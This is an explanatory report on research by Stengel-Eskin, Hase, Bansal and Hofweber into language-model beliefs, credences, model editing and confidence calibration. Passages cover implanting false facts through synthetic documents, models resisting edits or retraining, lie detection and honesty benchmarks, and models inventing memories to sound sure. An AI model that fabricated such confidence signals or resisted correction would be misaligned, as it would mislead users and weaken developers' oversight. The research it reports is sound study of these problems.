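# Elias Stengel-Eskin, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal on belief, confidence and persuasion in language models

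## The three researchers and what they mean by a model's belief

Elias Stengel-Eskin, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal are computer scientists who worked together at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In 2024 they released four linked papers about what a language model believes and how strongly, how its beliefs should change, how it should express confidence, and when it should let someone talk it out of an answer. Thomas Hofweber, a philosopher at UNC, co-wrote two of them.

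A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Developers usually build one in two stages. In pre-training, they run it over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually came next. The resulting model completes text well but does not reliably answer questions. In fine-tuning, they train it further on sample answers and on people's rankings of its answers, until it behaves like an assistant. According to the account below, whether a model has beliefs depends on what these stages select for.

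### Careers and joint papers

Bansal leads the MURGe-Lab at UNC. Stengel-Eskin joined the lab as a postdoctoral researcher in 2023, after a doctorate at Johns Hopkins University under Benjamin Van Durme. That earlier work already dealt with confidence and unclear language. Stengel-Eskin's 2023 publications include a study of whether the confidence of semantic parsers (programs that turn sentences into code or logical formulas) matches their accuracy, and a collection of ambiguous questions about images. Hase joined UNC's language-processing group in 2019 and finished a doctorate under Bansal in 2024, with a thesis on interpretable and controllable language models.

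Three of the joint papers date from June 2024. The first introduced LACIE, or listener-aware finetuning, a method for training a model to sound only as sure as it should. The second, *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024), worked out what it would take for a model to have beliefs and be subject to norms of coherence. Hase was first author of the third, a critique of model editing, the practice of changing a trained model so that it gives a new answer about one fact. Persuasion-balanced training, a method for teaching a model when to change its answer, followed in October 2024. All three researchers also co-wrote System-1.x, a July 2024 paper on planning, which is outside this report's topic.

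The group then dispersed. Hase began a residency at the AI company Anthropic in 2024, working with Sam Bowman on AI safety. In a post of 14 July 2025, Hase (2025) announced visiting posts at the research philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and in Stanford's language-processing group. His staff page, Schmidt Sciences' *Peter Hase*, now lists him as a Senior Science Associate there and a Visiting Research Scientist at Stanford. Stengel-Eskin moved to the University of Texas at Austin in autumn 2025, and UT Austin's *Elias Stengel-Eskin* lists him as an assistant professor of computer science. The two men's own news lists, which run into 2025, announce no new paper by all three after October 2024, though they record that conferences accepted the persuasion and planning papers in 2025.

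### Calibration and preference optimisation

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with a confidence of 0.8. If 80 answers are right, the model is calibrated. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. When confidence varies, researchers commonly sort the answers into bins by confidence and average the bins' gaps between confidence and accuracy. If 35 of 50 answers at 0.9 are right, and 30 of 50 at 0.6, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, and their average, called the expected calibration error, is 0.1.

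Good calibration does not require much knowledge. A forecaster who gives every coin toss a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone predict a toss. Some philosophers nonetheless treat calibration as a requirement on belief. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), which studies language models using Bayesian epistemology, lists this requirement as a "calibration norm", under which a degree of belief should equal the actual frequency of the event.

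The second tool is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which LACIE and persuasion-balanced training both use. The trainer collects pairs of responses to the same prompt and marks one of each pair as better. Training then makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the model as it was at the start. For a prompt *x* with preferred response *y⁺* and rejected response *y⁻*, the loss is

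$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the frozen copy, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how quickly the loss falls as the two models diverge. At the start the two models give the same probabilities, so the bracket is zero and the loss is −log 0.5, about 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the good response by 2 and lowers that of the bad one by 3, then with β at 0.1 the bracket is 0.5 and the loss drops to about 0.47.

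DPO moves a model towards whatever quality the trainer used to pick the winners, such as accuracy, politeness or agreement with the user. The formula has no term for truth. This matters for the philosophical argument because Hofweber and colleagues hold that whether a model has beliefs depends on what its training selects for.

### When an internal state counts as a belief

Hase had defended talk of model beliefs three years earlier, using a less demanding definition of belief. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), he and seven co-authors, including Bansal, drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that people predict animal behaviour accurately by first working out what the animals believe. They added that many stricter definitions would rule out beliefs that real people hold. They chose the word "belief" over "knowledge" because they wanted to study beliefs *of* a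 model, not knowledge stored *in* it. Their tests measured consistency. A model that accepts that vipers are vertebrates should also accept what follows from that, and changing this belief should not change logically unrelated ones.

Hofweber and colleagues want more than predictive usefulness. In a thin sense, a system is rational if it does what it is supposed to do. They are interested in a different sense, in which rationality depends on the internal states that produce the behaviour and how those states fit together. They also distinguish being irrational from being *arational*. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, while a toaster is arational because the standards of rationality do not apply to it. Their main question is whether those standards apply to language models.

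Hofweber and colleagues reject as too simple the argument that models have beliefs because they know things, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and knowing something requires believing it. Carrying information is not enough for belief. A person can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but the snow, which carries information as a dictionary does, knows nothing about wildlife.

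The four authors grant, for the sake of argument, that a model's internal states represent the world, setting aside the more familiar worry that they only track patterns in text. They still doubt that these states are beliefs. There are different kinds of representational state, each with its own standard of correctness. The standard for belief is truth, and a state without that standard is some other kind of state. Someone who isn't head chef at a French restaurant makes no mistake by imagining that they are, but if they believe it, their belief is defective, even if it gives them useful confidence in the kitchen.

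The internal states of a model that has only been pre-trained serve to predict text, and a state that improves prediction serves that purpose whether or not it is true. This holds even if the model builds an internal picture of the world in order to predict better. The training text might be easiest to learn with a picture that is simple and wrong, and that picture would then fully serve its purpose. True representations will often help, but only as a means to prediction. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that purely pre-trained models do not generally have beliefs.

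Fine-tuning can change this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training then adjusts the first model's weights to raise the predicted ratings. If raters reward truthfulness, training selects internal states partly for their contribution to true answers, and truth can become part of those states' function. The authors describe two other routes. One is perception, for instance a camera whose images affect the model's states much as sight affects a person's beliefs. The other is pre-training on text that developers chose because it is true. A corpus that just happened to be true would not be enough, because the argument depends on truth being part of the states' function.

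They admit that the first route faces a difficulty because raters reward what they believe to be true. This difficulty is more serious than their brief treatment suggests. If a rater shares a common misconception, a state that reproduces it has done exactly what training selected it for. By the reasoning that disqualified the pre-trained model, the standard of correctness would then be agreement with raters. They reply that people are in a similar position, since philosophers have long asked whether perception connects us to the world or only to how it appears. This comparison doesn't solve the problem for either models or people. The paper's conclusion also goes further than its argument. It counts models tuned on human feedback as tuned for truthfulness, but the earlier discussion lists truthfulness as one thing raters *can* reward, alongside helpfulness, concision and elegance.

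Other philosophers have reached a similar conclusion from the theory of representation. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the field, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn that a model trained to predict tokens may do more than predict tokens. They grant that next-token prediction looks unsuited to giving a model's states the function of representing the world. But they report an argument by Mollo and Millière that fine-tuning on human preferences can supply that function, because it favours states that contribute to factually accurate output. This argument is about whether models have representations, which Hofweber and colleagues take for granted, but the mechanism is the same.

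Researchers disagree most sharply about whether function is the right test of belief. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* argues that we can expect systems to track truth in many contexts because this helps them reach other goals, and that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. Hofweber and colleagues would accept the first claim but deny that tracking truth in this way is enough for belief. Experiments on belief need measurable criteria, and Millière and Buckner summarise four that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed: the state should track truth, cohere logically with other such states, be readable by the same method across topics, and guide the model's output. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) applied these criteria to large models and found strong sensitivity to truth and moderate coherence. Changing the models' internal activity along the "truth" direction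 reliably changed what they did.

Results like these cannot refute an argument about what states are *for*, but they make it less clear what the argument adds for someone who wants to predict a model's behaviour. Hase's later work is closer to the empirical side. In a Chicago talk, *AI Safety Through Interpretable and Controllable Language Models*, Hase (2025) argued that beliefs can explain model behaviour, in the sense that "core knowledge about the world determines downstream behavior". This view is much closer to the 2021 position than to the 2024 test.

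### From token probabilities to credence

Philosophers call the strength of a belief a credence and measure it from 0 to 1. A credence differs from a belief about probabilities. Someone who believes with credence 0.99 that Paris is in France is very sure of it, but need not have any opinion about chances. Language models assign probabilities to tokens, based on how likely each is to come next in a text. Hofweber and colleagues use what they call the Minimal Assent Connection to get from these probabilities to credences in whole propositions. They ask the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and look at the probability that it answers yes.

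They reach the definition by repairing two faulty versions. Suppose that after the question a model gives probability 0.5 to "yes", 0.1 to other ways of agreeing such as "indeed", 0.2 to ways of disagreeing, and 0.2 to replies that do neither, for example a statement that an AI cannot discuss the matter. Counting only "yes" gives a credence of 0.5, which is too low because the model could agree in other words. Summing over every form of assent gives 0.6, which is still too low, since the evasive replies have taken up probability without bearing on *p*. So the authors leave the evasions out and divide assent by assent plus dissent:

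$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)} = \frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.2} = 0.75$$

They suggest that using only the words "yes" and "no" may be enough in practice, though how closely this approximates the full measure has to be tested for each model.

Normalising leaves out the probability that the model declines to answer. A model with 0.006 on assent, 0.002 on dissent and the rest on declining therefore also gets a credence of 0.75. Leaving out that probability is right if the model declines because of a safety rule, but doubtful if it declines because it doesn't know the answer.

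The authors exclude phrases such as "I am quite sure that *p*" from the list of assents. A model should say it is certain only when its credence is high, and they regard this as a further norm of coherence. If these phrases helped determine the credence, nobody could use the credence to check whether the model uses them correctly. LACIE also addresses the match between a model's words and its confidence, but from the listener's side.

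The number may not measure strength of belief at all. Millière and Buckner report an argument that every current way of measuring a model's confidence is unreliable. If the model is asked for a figure, its answer is subject to the randomness of text generation. How often repeated answers agree depends on sampling settings that the user controls. Using output probabilities, as the Minimal Assent Connection does, raises a "bridging problem" of how to get from the probability of a string of symbols to credence in what the string means. Hofweber and colleagues connect the two by definition and support this with the observation that a "yes" *naturally* goes with believing. That is a reasonable starting point, but it is an assumption about models, and they offer no experiment to back it.

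Newer evidence supports them in one respect. If a model really holds a credence, it should express the same credence however it is asked. For example, a model that calls an event 60% likely should not turn down a bet on it at 2:1 odds. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that such mismatches are substantially rarer in the most capable models. The same study also raises a new problem for the 2024 definition. It let models reason in writing, branched the run, and elicited beliefs separately from each branch, and it found that beliefs shift meaningfully during deliberation. The Minimal Assent Connection measures belief from the reply that comes straight after the question, so for a model that reasons first, researchers have to decide at which point to measure it.

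The authors' measure captures "revealed belief", meaning what a model's answers show, and they stress that it fails for a model that can lie by answering contrary to what it believes. They doubt whether anyone can make sense of a model's beliefs independently of the text it produces. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, partly addresses this problem by asking several related questions and crediting the model with a belief only where the answers agree. A statement that contradicts the belief can then count as a lie. Larger models pass these consistency checks more often. The method still relies on the model's answers, so it would not detect a model that lied consistently.

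Reading beliefs from internal activity would avoid that problem, but the early results were poor. Millière and Buckner recount that Levinstein and Herrmann tested popular methods of building probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect truth in a model's activations. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the statements used in training. The 2026 findings on internal truth directions are more encouraging, though "moderate" coherence is a weak basis for a lie detector.

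### Why coherence should bind a model

If a model has beliefs and credences, the simplest norm for them forbids believing both *p* and not-*p*. Hofweber and colleagues see an obstacle in the training data. People learn from a world that contains no contradictions, but text from the internet contradicts itself, so a model that learns it faithfully should end up contradictory too. They resolve this with the same distinction they made for belief. The coherence norm does not apply to a purely pre-trained model, but it does apply to one tuned for truthfulness, because contradictory beliefs cannot all be true.

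For credences, they borrow an argument that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. If the aim is truth, a credence should be near 1 for truths and near 0 for falsehoods. The Brier score adds up the squared distances from those values, so lower is better. A model with credence 0.7 in both *p* and not-*p* scores 0.3² + 0.7², or 0.58, whichever is true. With 0.5 in each, it would score 0.50 whichever is true, so its incoherent credences are less accurate in every possible case. Joyce proved that for any set of credences that breaks the laws of probability, some set that obeys them is more accurate however the world turns out. The definition of credence doesn't require a model to obey these laws. A rational model ought to agree with not-*p* exactly as strongly as it disagrees with *p*, but a model that fails to do so still has credences.

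It is hard to test whether real models meet the norms, because a tuned model that contradicts itself may be failing at coherence or may still be doing its earlier task of matching text that contains contradictions. Hofweber and colleagues think telling these apart will probably require models pre-trained on synthetic text with a controlled amount of inconsistency, and the model-editing paper reports a first attempt.

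Others draw the line between irrational and arational differently. *Why ChatGPT Doesn't Think*, an article whose abstract appears on PhilPeople, argues that ChatGPT does not think, because thinkers are rational by nature and ChatGPT does not respond correctly to its evidence. On that view, the irrational believers that Hofweber and colleagues allow for are not believers, at least in bad enough cases. Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, recommend borrowing from social scientists, who have long had to decide when strange behaviour in another culture is irrational and when it is better explained in non-rational terms.

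All these norms concern beliefs held at one time. The standard norm for changing beliefs over time is to revise each credence by Bayes' theorem when evidence arrives. Hofweber and colleagues hold that this norm does not yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a system without perception. They allow that people also get evidence from what others tell them, and a passage in a prompt is much like being told something. Experimenters already treat it that way. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* put evidence into the prompts of models from five families, all of them pre-trained only, and found that the credences of larger and more capable models fit the theorem better. According to the 2024 account, no such norm applies to pre-trained-only models. The finding counts against expecting incoherent text to produce ever more incoherent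 models, but it does not contradict the account, since a system can conform to a norm that does not apply to it.

Editing a model's weights, by contrast, changes the model from outside, and the authors do not regard this as a rational process on the model's part. Yet the norms of coherence still apply to the resulting state. If an engineer changes one belief in a model that aims at truth, the model is then obliged to make its other beliefs cohere with the new one.

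## Why editing a single belief is an ill-defined task

Retraining a language model every time a fact changes would be very expensive, so researchers developed model editing as a cheaper alternative. They write the new fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Beyoncé, latest album and *Cowboy Carter*. They turn the subject and relation into a prompt ("Beyoncé's latest album is") and adjust the weights until the model completes it with *Cowboy Carter* rather than *Renaissance*. In 2024, this often took only 20 to 40 training steps on that one prompt. The researchers then try other prompts to check that the model's answers have changed where they depend on the new fact and stayed the same elsewhere. The edited model should now answer that Beyoncé has released eight studio albums, and should still answer that she was born in Texas.

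Hase, Hofweber and colleagues argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) that often nobody can say how far a change should spread. The new album presumably changes how many songs Beyoncé has written, but by how many? Does it bear on whether she has written a country album? The goal in earlier editing papers was to update a model while keeping its knowledge logically consistent. Belief revision, the branch of philosophy that studies how a rational agent should take in new information, has the same goal, and its main problems are unsolved.

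The classical theory of belief revision, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. Under AGM, an agent that learns something incompatible with its beliefs should give up the beliefs that explain and inform least, but philosophers have never agreed on how to pick them. AGM also treats belief as all or nothing. Hase and colleagues therefore use Bayesian revision of credences as their gold standard, following the usual argument that Bayesian agents can systematically beat others at prediction games such as betting.

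Their preprint of June 2024 lists 12 open problems, and the version Hase and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* later that year lists 13. Some concern how to define the task, and others concern how to build benchmarks. The rest arise because a model may have no beliefs to edit.

### What should follow from an edit

What a new fact implies depends on what the agent already believes. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the raven paradox, which the philosopher Carl Hempel described in 1945. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a green apple is evidence that all ravens are black. The strength of that evidence depends on how many unseen objects the observer thinks there are. If only one is left and it is a green apple, seeing it settles whether all ravens are black. If there are billions, the apple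 is very weak evidence. Two rational observers can therefore see the same apple and end up with different credences. A language model's background beliefs may also differ from its evaluator's, so an answer that seems strange after an edit could follow reasonably from the model's other beliefs. Evaluators would have to measure those beliefs to find out, and Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had done so.

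Another difficulty is that a new fact can be true in many possible worlds. Suppose a reliable source reports that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from some third country, so it's hard to say what probability the edited model should give to Obama's being American. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one, but in cases like this it isn't clear which world that is. The problem is common, because denying almost any true statement leaves several possibilities open. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, for example, they could live in many other places. In the Obama case, we can still check that the model gives both men the same probability of being American, but a model could pass this test of coherence with absurd probabilities.

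The problem of complete corrigibility concerns how much a model should let people change. A fully corrigible model would accept any edit, even one that conflicted with its other beliefs. Developers have reason to want this, since a model may resist a belief that everyone trusts today. To test an editing method properly, they would edit beliefs that many others depend on, but they do not know what the right result of those edits is. For example, if a model were edited to believe that the moon is made of cheese, it is unclear whether it should also believe that the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and told the public it was rock.

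Developers also have reason to want a model to resist some changes. Hase and colleagues point out that it should perhaps resist both false claims from users in conversation and retraining by someone who wants to strip out its safety training. But an editing method typically receives a bare pair such as "The Space Needle is in" and "London", with no source, evidence or conversation around it. A person who heard this would want to know who said so. If a benchmark doesn't specify who is asking for the change, researchers can't use it to distinguish a good refusal from a failed edit.

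The matter has become more pressing for models whose weights anyone can download. *Position: Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks*, presented at a 2025 machine-learning conference, warns that editing tools are effective, need little computing power and are hard to detect, and that people can share altered models without any check on what they changed. It calls for research on models that resist tampering. Such a model might also be hard for its own developer to correct, unless the developer has a way to edit it that outsiders lack.

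Even a well-defined edit can have more consequences than are worth working out. People think about something puzzling for a while and then move on. Hase and colleagues suggest that a model acting as an agent should make a similar trade-off between thinking further and moving on, and that comparisons between editing methods should control for the computation each one uses.

### Why the benchmarks are hard to build

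Even if the theory were settled, someone would still have to write down the right answers. If biologists discover a new species and a model learns that it is a vertebrate, how likely should the model think the animal is to be venomous? Most people don't know enough to answer, and experts may reasonably disagree. Averaging the experts' answers can produce a probability that none of them holds, such as 0.5 when half say 0.1 and half say 0.9.

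Existing datasets have more basic faults. One labels "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck" as true, though people disagree about what the phrase covers. Another labels "Los Angeles is known for its food" as false. A third accepts only "actor" as Tom Hanks's profession, although a Google search returned 13 professions.

Almost all evaluations also test whether a method can replace a true answer with a false one, although the practical purpose of editing is to correct errors. Hase's 2021 study found that planting a falsehood is easier than correcting a mistake. Mistakes are also getting harder to collect, because as models improve, the errors that remain are on questions few people can answer. The authors' most promising remedy is to use events that happened after a model's training data ends. *WikiBigEdit* uses real changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts. Its first release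 has more than 500,000 question-answer pairs, and its makers built it to grow automatically. It supplies new facts but not old misunderstandings, which may be harder to edit.

### Whose belief, and expressed how

The remaining problems concern whether a model has a belief to edit at all. Some researchers think of a language model as a simulator of the many authors whose text it learned from. On that view, beliefs belong to whichever author the model is currently imitating, and an edit without context might change only one of them. That could explain why edits often fail to carry over to differently worded prompts. Other researchers compare models to databases, whose contents are consistent only if the people in charge make them so. Hase and colleagues rely on their companion paper's account, in which fine-tuning for truthfulness can give a model beliefs of its own, but they admit that nobody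 knows how far current fine-tuning does this. An edit may therefore fail to spread because the editing method is flawed, because the model is generally unable to stay consistent, or because the model is only reproducing its training text, in which case the failure isn't an error.

Credences are difficult to edit because a model can express confidence through either the probability it gives an answer or the words it uses. Suppose a model is 80% confident that Beyoncé's last album is *Cowboy Carter*. It might give the title a probability of 0.8, or it might produce, with probability 1, the sentence "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it". Suppose an engineer wants to raise the credence to 95%. Setting the title's probability to 0.95 doesn't change the words that follow it, so the model may still state 80%. Training the model to state 95% every time pushes the title's probability to 1, which looks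 like certainty to anyone reading the probabilities. Researchers could edit one channel and ignore the other only if they knew which one reflects the model's real credence. Fine-tuning on human feedback seems to shift confidence from probabilities into words, or to suppress it, but researchers don't know by how much.

There is also little reason to expect a few steps of training on one prompt to produce rational revision. Pre-training uses a fixed body of text and fine-tuning a fixed set of ratings, and neither rewards a model for updating well when the world changes. The paper does cite a hopeful 2024 result by Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who found that during fine-tuning, models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved informative. If so, models may already have some ability to weigh evidence, which an editing method could use.

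### An artificial world with known answers

Hase and colleagues then built a simplified setting in which they could calculate what a rational agent would believe after an edit. They took 100,000 facts from Wikidata covering ten relations, and paired the relations so that one influences the other. For instance, where someone studied affects their likely occupation, and place of birth affects citizenship. They generated a corpus of 204 million tokens from these facts, using short, formulaic sentences. The corpus is deliberately noisy, with each fact appearing in ten sentences, at least six of which give the correct object. Other sentences call a statement true or false, or combine statements with "and", "or" and "not".

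They trained a model with 83 million parameters from scratch on this corpus, passing over it five times. It memorised more than 90% of the facts. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same corpus, to supply the credences that a rational agent would have. For a basic fact such as where someone studied, the Bayesian model starts with a count of 1 for every possible object and adds 1 each time a sentence names that object. With *K* possible objects, *N* sentences in all and *n* sentences naming object *o*, its credence in *o* is

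$$p(o) = \frac{1+n}{K+N}$$

For example, a person may have three possible universities, which appear in the corpus 8, 1 and 0 times. Adding a prior count of 1 to each gives 9, 2 and 1 out of 12, or credences of 0.75, 0.17 and 0.08. An edit in favour of the third university counts as *w* extra sentences naming it, which raises its credence to (1 + *w*)/(12 + *w*). The reported experiments use the smallest weight that brings the credence to at least 0.95, which here is *w* = 208, compared with the nine sentences already in the corpus. Ordinary benchmarks treat an edit as certain, which no finite number of sentences would justify.

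For a dependent fact, the Bayesian model averages over the possibilities for the fact it depends on:

$$p(\text{occupation}) = \sum_{\text{school}} p(\text{occupation}\mid\text{school})\;p(\text{school})$$

Suppose 70% of people who went to an architecture school are architects, compared with 10% of people who went to an art school. If someone went to the architecture school with probability 0.8 and otherwise to the art school, the probability that they are an architect is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. After an edit that raises the probability of the art school to 0.95, the probability that they are an architect should drop to 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.13.

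The authors edited the model with low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix and trains a small correction to add to it. They used a rank of one, so the correction is the product of a single column and a single row. Each edited matrix has about a million entries, but its correction has only 2,560 trainable numbers. Forty training steps raised the probability of the new object after the prompt. The authors ran 5,000 test cases and counted an answer as accurate if it matched the Bayesian model's most probable answer.

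| Fact tested | All edits, before → after | Edits that should change the dependent fact |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 96% → 100% | 90% → 100% |
| A possible dependent fact, same subject | 93% → 76% | 97% → 1% |
| Same relation, another subject | 92% → 91% | 91% → 90% |
| Another relation, another subject | 92% → 92% | 98% → 98% |

In one case, the edit changed Grace Stone Coates's university to San Salvador University. Her most probable occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the language model did not make that change. In his Chicago talk, Hase illustrated the same test with an edit from architecture school to art school, after which the model still answered "architect".

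Accuracy fell from 97% to 1% because the right answer changed, not because the model forgot anyone's occupation. A model that kept its old answers would score close to zero. The average over all edits hides most of this failure because most edits don't change the dependent answer. Edits that corrected facts the model had failed to learn also look almost harmless, because accuracy on dependent facts fell only from 100% to 97%.

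In the logical checks, the edited model completed "Grace Stone Coates educated at" with the new university but did not accept the statement that she was educated there as true. Across all edits, the average gap between the probability of the completion and the probability that the statement was true grew from 0.40 to 0.52. In the companion paper, Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence by its assent to a question, so by that standard the edit changed a completion without producing the belief.

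### How much the test proves

That gap was already 0.40 before any editing. The model had memorised sentences containing "and", "or" and "not", but it seems not to have learned what the words mean. The researchers concede that a larger model might do better. They tried only one editing method, though they cite evidence that it is competitive with the best specialised ones.

Their choice of Bayesian model matters more than they acknowledge. They note that other designs are possible, such as one that pools evidence from similar universities. But in theirs, everyone from the same university has the same distribution over occupations, and the sentences about Coates's own occupation count only as data about graduates in general. This rule fits their artificial world, because they generated the sentences that way, but it is a strange rule for the real world. Someone who had read several times that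 Coates was a producer, and then learned that she had studied somewhere else, would probably still think she was a producer. Some of the 99% failure rate therefore comes from testing the language model against a rule there was little reason to expect it to follow.

The experiment is also in tension with the companion paper, which exempts purely pre-trained models from norms of coherence. The test model is purely pre-trained, on text designed to contradict itself. The experiment measures how far the model falls short of a Bayesian ideal, but by the companion paper's standard, falling short does not make the model irrational.

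Later work has sometimes overstated the result. *BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark of how well models follow their users' changing opinions, cites the critique as showing that editing lacks both consistency and locality, the property of leaving unrelated facts unchanged. But in the critique's own test, average accuracy on facts about other subjects changed by at most two percentage points, and the evidence against locality comes from other work.

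### Whether to edit at all

Pinter and Elhadad (2023) had already argued in *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon* that editing cannot be a systematic remedy for factual errors, and that offering it as one encourages people to trust models for facts when they shouldn't. They prefer methods with clearer aims. In retrieval, a system looks facts up in an external store, which people can correct without changing the model. Attribution traces a model's statements to sources, and concept erasure removes a systematic bias. They don't ask researchers to abandon editing, but they would restrict language models to uses that don't depend on it. According to *Knowledge Updating?* (2025), they also argue that editing for factual accuracy conflicts with what pre-training optimises. Hofweber and colleagues make much the same point about pre-trained models and truth.

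Hase and colleagues answer that developers need to teach deployed models new facts and to control individual beliefs. They also note that, as Pinter and Elhadad acknowledge, the documents stored for retrieval may conflict with what is in the weights. Hase's *Research Statement* connects editing to safety, since a developer may want to remove a model's knowledge about bioweapons or cyberattacks. Retrieval can't remove that knowledge, although it can add new facts.

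For keeping facts up to date, the evidence since then favours Pinter and Elhadad. In 2025 Yang, Sun and colleagues, in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested editing methods on ordinary question answering and found that single edits succeeded 38.5% of the time, against 96.8% in earlier reports. The worst flaw in the earlier tests was teacher forcing, which means feeding the model the correct answer word by word while grading its next word. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) found that methods which edit weights consistently damaged models' core abilities, and that a simple retrieval system beat all of them in every condition. Hase and colleagues asked how far an edit's consequences should reach, but in realistic use many edits fail even for the edited fact itself.

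One explanation is that edits leave the stored knowledge in place. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) compares editing to an adversarial attack, a tiny change made to force a chosen output, and suggests that both work through hidden shortcuts in the network. This fits a 2023 study of where models store facts, in which Hase and his co-authors found no relationship between where a fact appeared to be stored and how well an edit there worked.

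Training can still change a model's beliefs, but it takes more than one sentence. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in models as large as Llama 70B and tested how deeply the models held them. One was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked the models to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Models with small, localised edits to their weights mostly failed to use the implanted fact, so the failure to spread is not limited to an 83-million-parameter model. Models fine-tuned on many synthetic documents that mentioned the fact did use it, and often kept to it when another model argued against it. Stating the fact in the prompt also affected the estimates, but models given it this way tended to drop it when challenged.

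Implanted facts that contradicted basic knowledge about the world remained fragile, and classifiers using the models' internal activity could tell all but the most plausible implanted facts from true ones. The documents may also spell out some of a fact's consequences, in which case their writer has done part of the revising for the model. Holding on to 450°F through a debate shows that the belief is deep, but it may not be a good sign, because a rational agent would give up the belief if it had good evidence against it.

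Supplying new information in the prompt avoids damage to the weights, but the model must then revise its beliefs as it reads. *AGM-Bench* tests this against the AGM theory, using 2,400 artificial reasoning scenarios and seven models. All seven usually accepted the new information and avoided contradiction, but they systematically changed more than they needed to and gave up beliefs that it did not affect. Over several rounds of revision, they also held on to information that had since been withdrawn. Models trained to reason, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 from early 2025, were better at a single revision but deteriorated faster over repeated ones. The high scores for accepting new information need some caution, because AGM's "Success" postulate requires an agent to believe whatever it has just learned, and a gullible model would pass as easily as a rational one.

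## Training a model to sound only as sure as it should

People who use a chatbot see its words and not its token probabilities, so they judge how sure it is from how it writes. A model can signal confidence explicitly, with a percentage or a phrase such as "I think", or implicitly, with an authoritative tone, extra detail or a story about where the answer came from. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal found models backing up their answers with invented memories, such as having seen a film in the cinema. Correcting a stated percentage doesn't remove these implicit signals, so the researchers measure calibration through the listener, the person or model that decides whether to accept an answer. The model that answers, called the speaker, is well calibrated if the probability of correctness that the listener infers from its words matches how often it is right.

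The idea comes from pragmatics, the study of how people interpret language in context. In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice described maxims that good conversational partners follow, including being truthful. Listeners assume that speakers follow this maxim, so they take a confident tone as a sign of knowledge. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trace models' overconfidence to missing feedback, since pre-training doesn't tell a model whether its answers are right or how a listener would take them. Human ratings could supply feedback about listeners, but earlier researchers found that models tuned on ratings were worse calibrated, and attributed this to ratings that penalise hedging.

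### From trivia questions to preference pairs

To make training data, the researchers had the small open model Mistral-7B answer 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large general-knowledge dataset, ten times each. They prompted it to answer in a sentence or two that reflected how confident it was and why. They then used a follow-up prompt to extract the short answer, which counted as right if it exactly matched one of the accepted forms of the correct answer.

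Mistral-7B also served as the listener. The researchers instructed it to ignore its prior knowledge and judge only how confident each response sounded, but it still accepted most answers that it had generated itself. They replaced the answer in each response with a placeholder so that the listener had to base its judgment on the surrounding wording. The listener gave a probability of accepting each response, and anything above 0.66, the median in the training data, counted as acceptance.

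The next step ranks the outcomes. Here are four invented responses to the question "Which planet does the moon Titan orbit?", with the decision a listener would probably make about each:

| Response | Answer | Listener | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Saturn. Titan is its largest moon, and a probe landed there in 2005." | Right | Accepts | Joint first |
| "Jupiter, maybe? I'm really just guessing." | Wrong | Rejects | Joint first |
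| "It might be Saturn, but I'm not at all sure." | Right | Rejects | Third |
| "Jupiter, no doubt about it. Galileo discovered it in 1610." | Wrong | Accepts | Last |

Four responses make six pairs. One pair is a tie, and each of the other five has a preferred and a rejected response for DPO. From the real data, the researchers kept 2,757 pairs of each of these five types, matching the rarest type, for a total of 13,785. They then trained each speaker for at most 250 steps.

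This ranking does not reward correctness by itself. The hesitant wrong answer, "Jupiter", ties with the confident right answer, "Saturn", and beats the hesitant "Saturn". Of the five types of pair, two favour a right answer over a wrong one, one favours a wrong answer over a right one, and two compare answers that are both right or both wrong. The data therefore favour correct answers only mildly.

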